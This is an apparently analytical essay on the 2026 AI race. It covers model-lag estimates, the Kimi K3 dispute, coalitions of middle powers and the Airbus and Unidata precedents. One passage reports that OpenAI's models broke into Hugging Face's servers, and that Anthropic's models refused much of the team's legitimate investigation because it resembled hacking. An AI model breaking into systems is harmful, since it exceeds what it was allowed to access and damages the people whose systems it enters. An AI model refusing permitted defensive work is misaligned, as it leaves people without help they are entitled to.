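| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

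Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch's two estimates cover many of the same models. The estimates differ partly because one covers a longer period, which includes the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. They also use different rules for catching up. In the first, a Chinese model had to come within one point of an American one. In the second, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled results and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

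That rule is generous, and the lag grows from four months to six if Epoch AI requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher. Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. V4 Pro was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own figures, but it did much worse on the non-public tests that CAISI included. It solved 44 percent of a private software test, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5, and 46 percent of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent. The two models were almost equal in competition mathematics. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models generally do worse on non-public tests, and thinks their developers may train harder for the public ones.

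The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI, as a government body, probably has its own political agenda. The article notes that the gap is widening in CAISI's chart but holding steady in the index of the independent firm Artificial Analysis. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it's hard to attribute the eight-month gap to cherry-picking.

### What eight months means for a task

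A lag in months doesn't tell a user how much worse the model is. CAISI's method gives a better idea. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the reported scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 99 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would do only slightly better.

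So the premium can be small for routine work and very large for difficult work. It seems to be larger still for long tasks. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the lag in AISI's results is somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks than on its 70 tests of narrow skills.

CAISI compared China's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. A company with thousands of routine tasks may reasonably prefer V4 Pro to a better model that costs several times as much.

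### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages. In a broader ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until a few weeks earlier, at 40 percent lower cost. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 outscored Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12.

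Moonshot's list left out hacking, advanced mathematics and work with very long documents. scaling01 calculates that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch's index but less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in mathematics.

Kimi K3 compared less well with American models in hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model is given a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. The most capable American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American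 models. These results are preliminary and come from a narrow set of tests, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents this pattern as support for the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. That is plausible because a distilled model can learn only from the answers the original gives, and Anthropic's public models refuse many requests to write attacks. But a lab that concentrated on ordinary coding might get the same results.

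Kimi K3 mattered commercially, as Axios said, but it did not end the American lead. scaling01 projects that, if past trends continue, Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This forward gap is longer than the backward gap, the time since American models were at the Chinese models' current level, because American models are improving faster. The forward gap is also more relevant to a country that has just lost access to a leading American model, since it measures how long the country would wait for an open replacement as good as the one it lost.

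### The estimates from autumn 2026

Newer figures seem to conflict. In early October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

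The 3 percent gap is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, which can't be converted into months. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. The 18-point gap is partly due to Artificial Analysis having recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. But some of the change is real, since Fable 5.2 is newer than any model in the October comparison.

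Tom's Hardware puts the lag at up to nine months, but this is closer to a forecast than a measurement. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and assumes the lag will grow as Chinese labs lose access to rented chips and find American models harder to distil. The article also cites an Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Overall, the evidence fits a lag of around half a year on broad tests, shorter on popular public tests and longer on private ones.

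### Models that outsiders can't test

All these figures compare models that people outside the labs can use. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got it six weeks later, and the public got Fable 5, which has about the same estimated score, in June. For those three and a half months, a comparison of public models would have understated the American lead. Epoch AI lists unreleased models among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

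Chinese labs may be holding models back as well, though scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety testing and so release sooner. Nobody outside the labs knows the current difference. It could be large, because Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the weaknesses in internet cryptography that they announced in December 2026.

How much it matters to be months behind depends on the organisation. A French bank should compare released models, since those are the only ones it can buy. A defence ministry has to worry about unreleased models that the American and Chinese governments might be able to use before anyone else knows they exist.

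### Mistral Large 4 as a test

Mistral provides the best recent evidence of what a company outside the United States and China can do. The French developer previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published its weights on 29 October. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, ranks France third in the world because of the model, but finds it technically less spectacular than its publicity.

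Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France. At the ratio of chips to power in Leicht's budget, the cluster would hold about 5,500 chips, or 0.2 percent of the number Leicht thinks a frontier competitor needs. This may slightly understate the computing power Mistral used, since some of its experiments may have run elsewhere.

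Artificial Analysis tested the preview of Mistral's Large 4 and rated it roughly equal to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but found that it cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral reports that three more weeks of training, in which the model attempted tasks and got feedback, then raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent. By Mistral's figures, GLM-5.3 also scores 41 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9 percent. Mistral also says the final model uses 47 percent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3.

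If the results hold up, Mistral, a European company, has caught up with the best Chinese open-weight models on coding, at a tiny fraction of the cost of Leicht's project. That would be strong evidence that third countries can be more than customers, but much weaker evidence that Mistral could lead. Its Large 4 model solves about two-thirds as many of these tasks as Anthropic's best model, and it reached that level after others had shown what was possible.

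### Whether second place is worth anything

Leicht opposes funding a model that ends up somewhat behind. If the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and Washington can't be trusted to share them, he regards anything less than a frontier system as "sovereignty theatre". Reed, who summarises an interview with Leicht, warns that a dominant power might want a weaker country's land or a military base, and that the country would have no economic leverage to refuse.

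Leicht accepts that fast followers, developers that stay a fairly steady distance behind the leaders, would be enough if the frontier turned out to matter less. Others value fast followers even if the frontier does matter, because nobody can revoke a model that a country has already downloaded. Nolan quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, who says that business continuity is the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. Stock has a commercial interest in saying so, but the US order of June 2026 gave those customers a good reason to ask. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with domestic capacity that they could use if the guarantee failed.

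The better model is sometimes less useful. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's team tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Both refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

The two sides are worried about different losses. A hospital can still use last spring's model to summarise patient records next year, because the model only has to be good enough for the task. But a country defending its power grid needs a model that can keep up with the attacker's. If the attacker's model can take over a browser in half the cases and the defender's in none, the fallback may not help much. Leicht's argument is therefore strong for security and for industries where a small edge wins the market, but weak for most current government and business uses of AI. The Stanford memo notes that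 many governments haven't worked out which of their uses fall into each group.

### Whether followers can keep following

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how such labs stay close to the leaders despite this gap. Inventing or copying methods gives them no advantage, because the leaders do both too. Only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders. Epoch guesses that it reduces the compute followers need severalfold, but still less than tenfold.

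The followers' position depends partly on what the leaders let them see. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips. If the lag grows in 2027, this will be the most likely reason.

#### AI that does AI research

Automated research could widen the gap between two labs' models even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose one lab is six months behind another, and AI doubles a lab's research speed once its models reach a certain level. In the six months before the follower reaches that level, the leader does research that would previously have taken twelve months, so the gap between their models doubles.

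The disadvantage of being behind can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Something similar may already have happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Being six months behind now means a bigger difference in ability than it did in 2023.

The lag in months would also grow if the leaders used their larger stock of chips to run many more AI researchers than the followers. In April 2026 Epoch judged that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but are less sure how much it will speed up improvements in the models.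 This uncertainty matters more for third countries than any current lag figure.

#### Whether the open releases will continue

An open model kept as a fallback needs replacing as it ages, and most of the best replacements have come from Chinese companies that could stop giving them away. Companies have switched between open and closed models before. Epoch notes that Meta moved towards closed models after Mark Zuckerberg championed open ones in 2024, and that Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has lately leaned towards closed releases. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, and companies that are losing money have a reason to charge for their best models.

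The Chinese government may also restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the draft covers running restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

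As written, this is mild, and it can't affect models that people have already downloaded. But future open releases could require Beijing's permission, much as access to American models began to require Washington's in June. Stock cites this possibility as a reason to buy from Mistral instead. He has a point, because a European open-weight developer would become far more valuable to other countries if the Chinese releases stopped, even if it never got closer to the frontier.

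### What would settle the matter

Results on private tests and long tasks would be more informative than another public ranking. If Chinese or European models came within two or three months of the leaders on these, it would be hard to argue that only the leading models matter. The forecast range for a Chinese model matching Mythos Preview's score ends in June 2027. If none has done so by then, the gap is growing faster than past trends implied.

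Prices also suggest that many customers still find the leading models worth paying extra for. If near-leading models were good enough for most buyers, American labs would have to cut their prices towards those of the open alternatives, but The Decoder observed in May that the top American models were getting more expensive.

It would help to know when the labs finish training their models, as well as when they release them. Someone should also find out what Anthropic's foreign customers lost during the 18 days in June when they had to do without Fable 5. If most of them switched to another model and carried on, Fable 5 was worth little extra to them, whatever the benchmarks indicated.

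## Whether a coalition would hold together under pressure

Most plans for changing the race depend on several governments keeping a joint promise for years. The promise might be to fund a shared lab, withhold chipmaking machines or refuse to trade with countries outside a treaty. Each member gives something up, but the benefit depends on what all of them do. A superpower that dislikes the plan can therefore offer just one member a better separate deal. Taking such a deal and leaving or undercutting the coalition is called defection.

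### A worked example

Suppose five countries agree to bargain together for access to American models. The numbers here are invented. If all five stay, each gets access worth $10 billion and bears $4 billion in costs, such as lost exports. Each departure weakens the group and cuts every remaining member's benefit by $3 billion. A country that leaves gets nothing from the group and pays none of its costs.

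| Members | Benefit to each | Cost to each | Gain from staying | Offer that makes one leave | The same offer with a deposit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | over 6 | over 11 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | over 3 | over 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | over 0 | over 5 |

Washington can win over the first country for slightly more than $6 billion and the second for slightly more than $3 billion. The other three then gain nothing by staying. Washington would therefore spend about $9 billion to break up an arrangement worth $30 billion to its members. It might pay even less, because a member that expects two others to leave would accept almost any offer. A credible threat to impose $7 billion of tariffs on any country that stays has the same effect as a $7 billion offer to leave.

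If each country first pays a $5 billion deposit into a common fund and forfeits it by leaving, the first two offers must exceed $11 billion and $8 billion. This raises the price of breaking the coalition from $9 billion to $19 billion. Members that stay lose nothing if they get their deposits back at the end.

The deposit matters more when the coalition can't keep outsiders from sharing the benefit. If the five wanted safer AI instead of access, a country that left would still get the $7 billion benefit that the other four secured, without paying the $4 billion cost. That is more than the $6 billion it gains by staying, so it would leave even if no one offered it anything. With the deposit, it would gain only $2 billion by leaving, so it would stay.

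A deposit that members lose if they leave the coalition is hard to arrange in practice. Someone has to hold the money where a government can't take it back, and a government that expects the others to leave may refuse to pay in. A superpower that badly wants a member to leave can also repay its deposit. The $500 billion lab project has a similar safeguard, because members could not withdraw their money early. Washington's unreliability also gives coalitions some help, because a separate deal with the United States is worth less to a government that has watched the American technology deal with Britain stall.

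### What Pax Silica and WAICO ask of their members

The United States and China have each built an AI coalition. Neither asks much of its members so far.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding access to AI. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains that the declaration isn't a treaty and doesn't appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration without signing it.

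Members of Pax Silica mainly hope for investment. The founders said they intended to pursue joint ventures and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The Philippines, which joined later, expects an industrial hub in New Clark City.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. All ten agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and resolved to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. The declaration sets no penalties. According to a footnote, some participants mean artificial intelligence where the text refers to "super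 intelligence".

WAICO looks firmer on paper, because China founded it with a formal agreement between governments. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the signing on 16 July 2026, describes an independent organisation in Shanghai that will promote cooperation on AI and its governance, but mentions no duties for members. The 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

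No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO, but in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, Milev (2026) warns against dismissing it as theatre and thinks it can shape how the world uses AI even though it lacks formal authority. WAICO offers developing countries help in building their own AI capabilities and a voice in technical standards. China also offers money outside WAICO. The research lab AidData has found Chinese official grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to an Associated Press story in Business Standard.

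The growing membership of both groups is poor evidence that coalitions hold together. A country has little reason to leave a group if it hasn't promised much, and nobody has yet asked these members to give up something important to them.

### How countries have avoided choosing

The EU took six months to join Pax Silica. According to Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, it declined to sign at the launch and joined only after deliberating at length and settling a disagreement with France. EU ambassadors authorised the signature in late June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty.

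The Commission announced its signature on 25 June, while the American order of 12 June was still keeping Anthropic's best public model from European users. European governments joined the American group even though the order had hit every ally at once, a shock that should push middle powers together. The decision had been in preparation for months and the ban was short, so a worse shock might still push them together. But the episode is a bad sign for a united front next time.

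Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai in July. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025, according to local officials.

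In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the department warned in the draft that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides* reports that the draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment, not merely a subscription. The draft did not name China, and Business Today's *Can't have both* noted that the letter's timing and final wording were still uncertain.

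It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter. In October the State Department publicly took much the same position, telling the Associated Press that trusted partners in Pax Silica can't be "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" leaves room for a country to sign up with Beijing and then do little. As of 22 October, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both groups. Earlier that month, Kazakh companies had signed an initial agreement with an American developer for a large data centre.

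Under the draft letter, a country that joined China's group would lose the benefits of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan joined both, but Washington has apparently not withdrawn its benefits, probably because Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants and expelling it would push it towards China. A coalition of middle powers would have the same trouble punishing a member it needed. The warning may still have deterred other countries, since no others were known to have joined both groups by late October.

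Singapore has been more careful. It helped found Pax Silica and was then invited to join WAICO. In September its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the government was considering the invitation alongside its other engagements, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. It was still considering the invitation in late October, and three weeks later it signed the San Francisco Declaration. Delaying its answer keeps China interested without giving Washington a reason to punish Singapore.

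Indonesia helped found WAICO and has not signed Pax Silica, but it has nickel and copper that both superpowers want. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said Indonesia should be able to belong to both groups and choose the best system.

### The case for cohesion

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known argument for a coalition at Davos in January 2026. *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* (Dye, 2026) reports that Carney described a rupture in the world order and acknowledged that the loss of the old order was real, even though countries had applied its rules inconsistently. He argued that middle powers should respond by uniting to protect their security, deepen their economic ties and solve global problems. On this view, a country can no longer stay independent by dealing with each superpower separately, because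 both now use other countries' dependence as a weapon.

Severe shocks prompted the speech. Trump had threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and China was using its control of critical minerals for strategic ends. Dye gives some evidence that such pressure brings countries together. The EU sped up trade deals with India and with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, because American tariffs made alternatives more urgent. But each side gains directly from a trade deal, whereas an export ban would cost each member money for the sake of the group.

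Another argument is that middle powers have complementary strengths. Liu gives the example of photonic parts, which move data with light and are used with advanced AI chips. The French company Soitec makes the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor makes the wafers, and Lumentum in the United States and Sivers in Sweden make the lasers. Liu thinks small coalitions built around such links would spread leverage evenly enough to deter a superpower.

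Complementary contributions give members a good reason to form a coalition, but they also make it easier to break. If every member supplies something essential, the superpower needs only one defection to stop the whole chain. In the worked example, the first departure would then wipe out most of the benefit instead of $3 billion of it. Liu's example also includes an American company, which Washington could order to stop supplying the others.

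### The case against

Dye doubts that middle powers have enough in common. The developing countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, which tried to stay out of both Cold War camps, shared a belief in sovereignty and a memory of colonial rule. Today's proposed coalition would include both former colonies and the countries that colonised them. Its prospective members also disagree about Russia. Europe regards Russia as a threat to its existence, while India and South Africa hold military exercises with it. European governments would hesitate to share sensitive technology with a partner that trades it with Moscow.

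Potential members differ even on whether to make binding promises. Dye observes that Western governments see treaties and alliances as a source of strength, while many in the global South see them as a threat to their freedom of action. This is a serious problem for a broad coalition that needs deposits or automatic penalties, because the countries whose population and minerals it would need are among the least inclined to accept such terms.

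It is harder to put a price on security than on access to chips. A government that relies on the American military would have to weigh its share of an AI lab against the protection of its territory, and no plausible deposit would make up for losing that protection. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy told the Associated Press that aligning with Washington may be vital even for Britain and Germany, because they need American data centres and chips. Most of the rich countries that could pay for a coalition are in a similar position.

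Vetoes make defection even easier. If every member must approve each important step, a superpower can win over one government and have it vote no while it stays in the coalition and keeps its deposit. EU sanctions and long-term budgets both require unanimous approval. The EU's 2023 anti-coercion law partly addresses the problem by letting a qualified majority of governments find that another country is coercing a member, which opens the way to trade retaliation.

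Southeast Asia has had an even harder time agreeing. Seven members of ASEAN, the region's main organisation, have signed up for WAICO and two for Pax Silica, and Teo told parliament that ASEAN has no position on either. Liu describes ASEAN as uniting its members around non-alignment between the United States and China, but while they may all want to avoid taking sides, each is doing so separately.

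Stewart Patrick takes a middle position in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. He accepts that two superpowers still dominate and may try to thwart middle powers, whose interests and values conflict with one another. He therefore expects different groups of countries to join different projects rather than form a consistent united front, and he thinks digital technology is a promising subject for some of these projects. Their success will depend on whether the countries involved can agree on goals, find the money and manage opposition at home.

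Patrick's forecast fits what countries did in 2026 better than either of the others, but it is discouraging for people who want to put pressure on Washington. Shifting groups can share research or test models together, and a member that drops out does limited damage. A threat to stop selling lithography machines, however, might have to last a year before it hurt anyone, which would give Washington time to look for a member willing to defect.

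### What middle powers have actually bound themselves to

The EU has gone furthest in binding its members together. All 27 are already subject to one AI law that EU institutions can enforce, and they follow common rules for funding the planned gigafactories. Seven of them have also launched a joint lab, EFAI.

Beyond the EU, the main binding agreement is a convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a separate and larger body. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU ratified it in May 2026. Canada and Japan signed it in February 2025, but the database lists no ratification for either. Georgia signed both this convention and the WAICO agreement, which suggests that governments don't see the two as rivals. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't require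 anyone to share chips or turn down an American offer.

No group of middle powers outside the EU appears to have made a binding promise to fund frontier AI or withhold supplies together. They have issued declarations instead. In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised a joint call for control of frontier AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the EU, Singapore and 19 other countries backed it, but the United States and China did not. The backers asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and make verification possible.

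Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, and the leaders met online on 28 October to discuss what to do next. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* describes Wong's suggestion that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines do. The proposal is modest but sensible. Members would give up little and learn something useful from each other's reports, and a superpower would have hardly any reason to bribe one of them to leave. The governments would also get some practice at keeping a joint commitment before they try a more demanding one.

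### Whether refusing to choose brings influence

A country might do better by staying out of any coalition and letting the superpowers compete for it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing needs to court third countries to build its alternative, while Washington already has a network of allies. This gives some power to what Chan calls swing countries.

Kazakhstan shows how much a swing country can get. It has about 21 million people, and its planned data centre valley would have 100,000 advanced chips, the minimum for one of the EU's three large gigafactories. The minister plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027, roughly enough to power all the chips at the chip-to-power ratio in Leicht's budget. A coalition of middle powers probably couldn't have offered this, because none of them makes such chips.

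Kazakhstan's hedging has benefited the country more than it has changed the US-China race. The chips need American licences, and another country with cheap electricity could host them if Kazakhstan refused. Hedging countries also compete with each other for the same investments, so each has less bargaining power as more of them hedge. That power also depends on the rivalry. If the new AI safety channel between Washington and Beijing led to a real settlement, both would have less reason to court other countries.

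Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that Kazakhstan is in a very precarious position. Dye describes a more optimistic theory by the scholar Amitav Acharya, who compares the world to a multiplex cinema in which countries choose which films to watch. India has long chosen its partners this way, buying American weapons, keeping up its friendship with Russia and taking Chinese investment. Dye thinks the theory is under strain because access to either superpower's technology now comes with more conditions.

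Hedgers may still have constrained both superpowers without coordinating. If enough useful countries insist on dealing with both sides, neither superpower can demand exclusivity without losing some of them. Washington's apparent tolerance of Kazakhstan is early evidence, though only one case. This constraint would keep both countries' technology available in much of the world, but it wouldn't slow either side down or give anyone else a say over the leading models.

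### What would show that a coalition can bind itself

The strongest evidence that a coalition would hold together under pressure would be a member publicly turning down a good separate deal and staying. Payments into a joint fund that governments could not recover if they left, or matching laws that automatically restricted exports when Washington cut off one member, would also be better evidence than another declaration, which would show little even with a hundred signatures. Majority voting, or a promise in advance to compensate members for retaliation, would also make a coalition harder to break.

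The MATCH Act may soon provide a test. If it becomes law, the Netherlands and Japan will have only months to decide how to respond, and both have a great deal to lose. Agreeing on a common response and refusing to negotiate separately would be the most convincing sign so far that middle powers can act together under pressure. If each goes to Washington for its own exemption, a much more expensive coalition would probably split too.

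## What earlier technology rivalries show

Advocates of a coalition to build AI often cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker that caught up with its American rivals. Airbus is well known because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide by itself to how another attempt would go. A fairer test has to include other kinds of challenger, such as the Marconi radio company and Japan's chipmakers, and at least one failure. This section uses Unidata, a European computer consortium that collapsed in 1975. The sample still leans towards success, because historians write little about joint ventures that never started.

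### Airbus and Unidata

European governments backed both ventures at about the same time, each against a dominant American industry, so the difference in outcome is informative.

By 1985, American companies had supplied 83.7 percent of the civil jets delivered in the West, according to Sandholtz's *High-Tech Europe* (1992). Britain and France had each tried to compete alone, but Britain's Comet had a disastrous structural flaw and France's Caravelle sold poorly. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025) reports that deliveries by British and French manufacturers fell by half between 1960 and 1967. An official British report concluded in 1965 that collaboration with Europe was the only hope left.

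In 1967 France, West Germany and Britain agreed to fund a European airliner. Britain dropped out before the remaining partners formed Airbus in 1970, because the designers preferred a cheaper American engine to one from Rolls-Royce. Roger Béteille, who led the programme, shrank the aircraft from 300 seats to about 250 after learning that Air France and Lufthansa wanted a smaller one. He made English the project's language and banned metric measurements to help sales in the United States.

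Airbus's A300 entered service in 1974 and sold badly outside Europe's state-owned airlines. Airbus won its first American customer in 1977 by letting Eastern Airlines try four aircraft for one dollar, an offer no ordinary private company could have afforded. By 1984 Airbus had 18 percent of deliveries, against Boeing's 54 percent. In 2025 it delivered 793 aircraft to Boeing's 600, although Boeing won more net orders, according to Air Data News' *Boeing edges Airbus in net aircraft orders in 2025*.

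Governments had to wait a long time for Airbus to become profitable. American Compass (2023), an American think tank, dates its first operating profit to 1990, 20 years after the launch, while Works in Progress dates profitability to the mid-1990s. Outsiders could not check at the time because Airbus's legal form let it keep its accounts private. American Compass counts over $22 billion of launch aid by 2018, in loans that Airbus repaid through a royalty on aircraft sales, while the US Trade Representative's *WTO Appellate Body confirms landmark decision* puts the aid at about $15 billion.

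Either total is small by the standards of AI. Leicht's coalition lab would cost about $125 billion a year, more than five times the larger estimate of Airbus's launch aid over half a century. Even if that estimate were tripled to allow for inflation, it would be less than the lab's cost for one year.

The United States fought back mainly through trade law. *WTO Dispute Settlement Proceedings* describes a 1992 agreement that limited government support on both sides. The United States withdrew from it in October 2004, just as Boeing was about to lose its lead, and brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Europe filed a case over aid to Boeing the same day. In 2019 the WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, but by then Airbus was the larger company.

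Washington did not cut off Airbus's supply of American engines, though doing so would have hurt the company much more in the early years. American parts made up as much as 40 percent of the cost of the first models, so American suppliers also profited from each sale. Airbus's salesmen stressed this when they visited American airlines.

#### How Unidata fell apart

In computing, Europe competed with IBM. Peter Hall, a former executive of the British computer company ICL, recalls in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2005) that the American government once refused to let France's atomic energy authority buy a CDC 6600, a very powerful computer. France responded in the 1960s with Plan Calcul, a state programme that led to a national computer company, CII. European politicians reacted in much the same way in June 2026, when the US government's order cut their countries off from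 Fable 5.

In July 1973 CII agreed with the Dutch company Philips and the German company Siemens to develop a full family of computers under the name Unidata. Together the three had 9 percent of the European market. Philips was to make the two smallest machines, CII the two largest, and CII and Siemens the ones in between. By 1975 Siemens and Philips were selling theirs, but CII was behind schedule. Several committees with members from all three companies ran the venture, and they worked slowly, so the partners decided to set up a joint headquarters in Brussels.

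CII asked the French government to support this while officials disagreed about the company's future. In May 1975 the government announced that CII would merge with Honeywell-Bull, which an American company controlled. Siemens and Philips would not share their plans with a partner that had American owners, and Unidata dissolved in December. France had in effect taken a better separate deal, as people fear a member of an AI coalition would, and its departure alone was enough to end the project.

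Explanations differ on why Airbus survived and Unidata didn't. Works in Progress stresses leadership. Airbus had a few people who could make unpopular decisions, while Unidata's members pushed their own designs and duplicated one another's engineering. Hall thinks voters loved aircraft and knew nothing about computers, so politicians spent too little on computers in the early years. Sandholtz argues that governments consider cooperating only after their national policies have failed. Those policies had already failed in aircraft, but each government still had hopes for its own computer company.

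Sandholtz's explanation fits the details best. Two years before Unidata, engineers from CII and ICL had agreed on the outline of a joint range of processors, but CII pulled out after Plan Calcul received more money. By Hall's figures, France, West Germany and Britain spent about £535 million on their computer industries over roughly a decade, but IBM's market share hardly changed. If Sandholtz is right, France may be a difficult partner in an AI coalition as long as it can hope Mistral will succeed without one.

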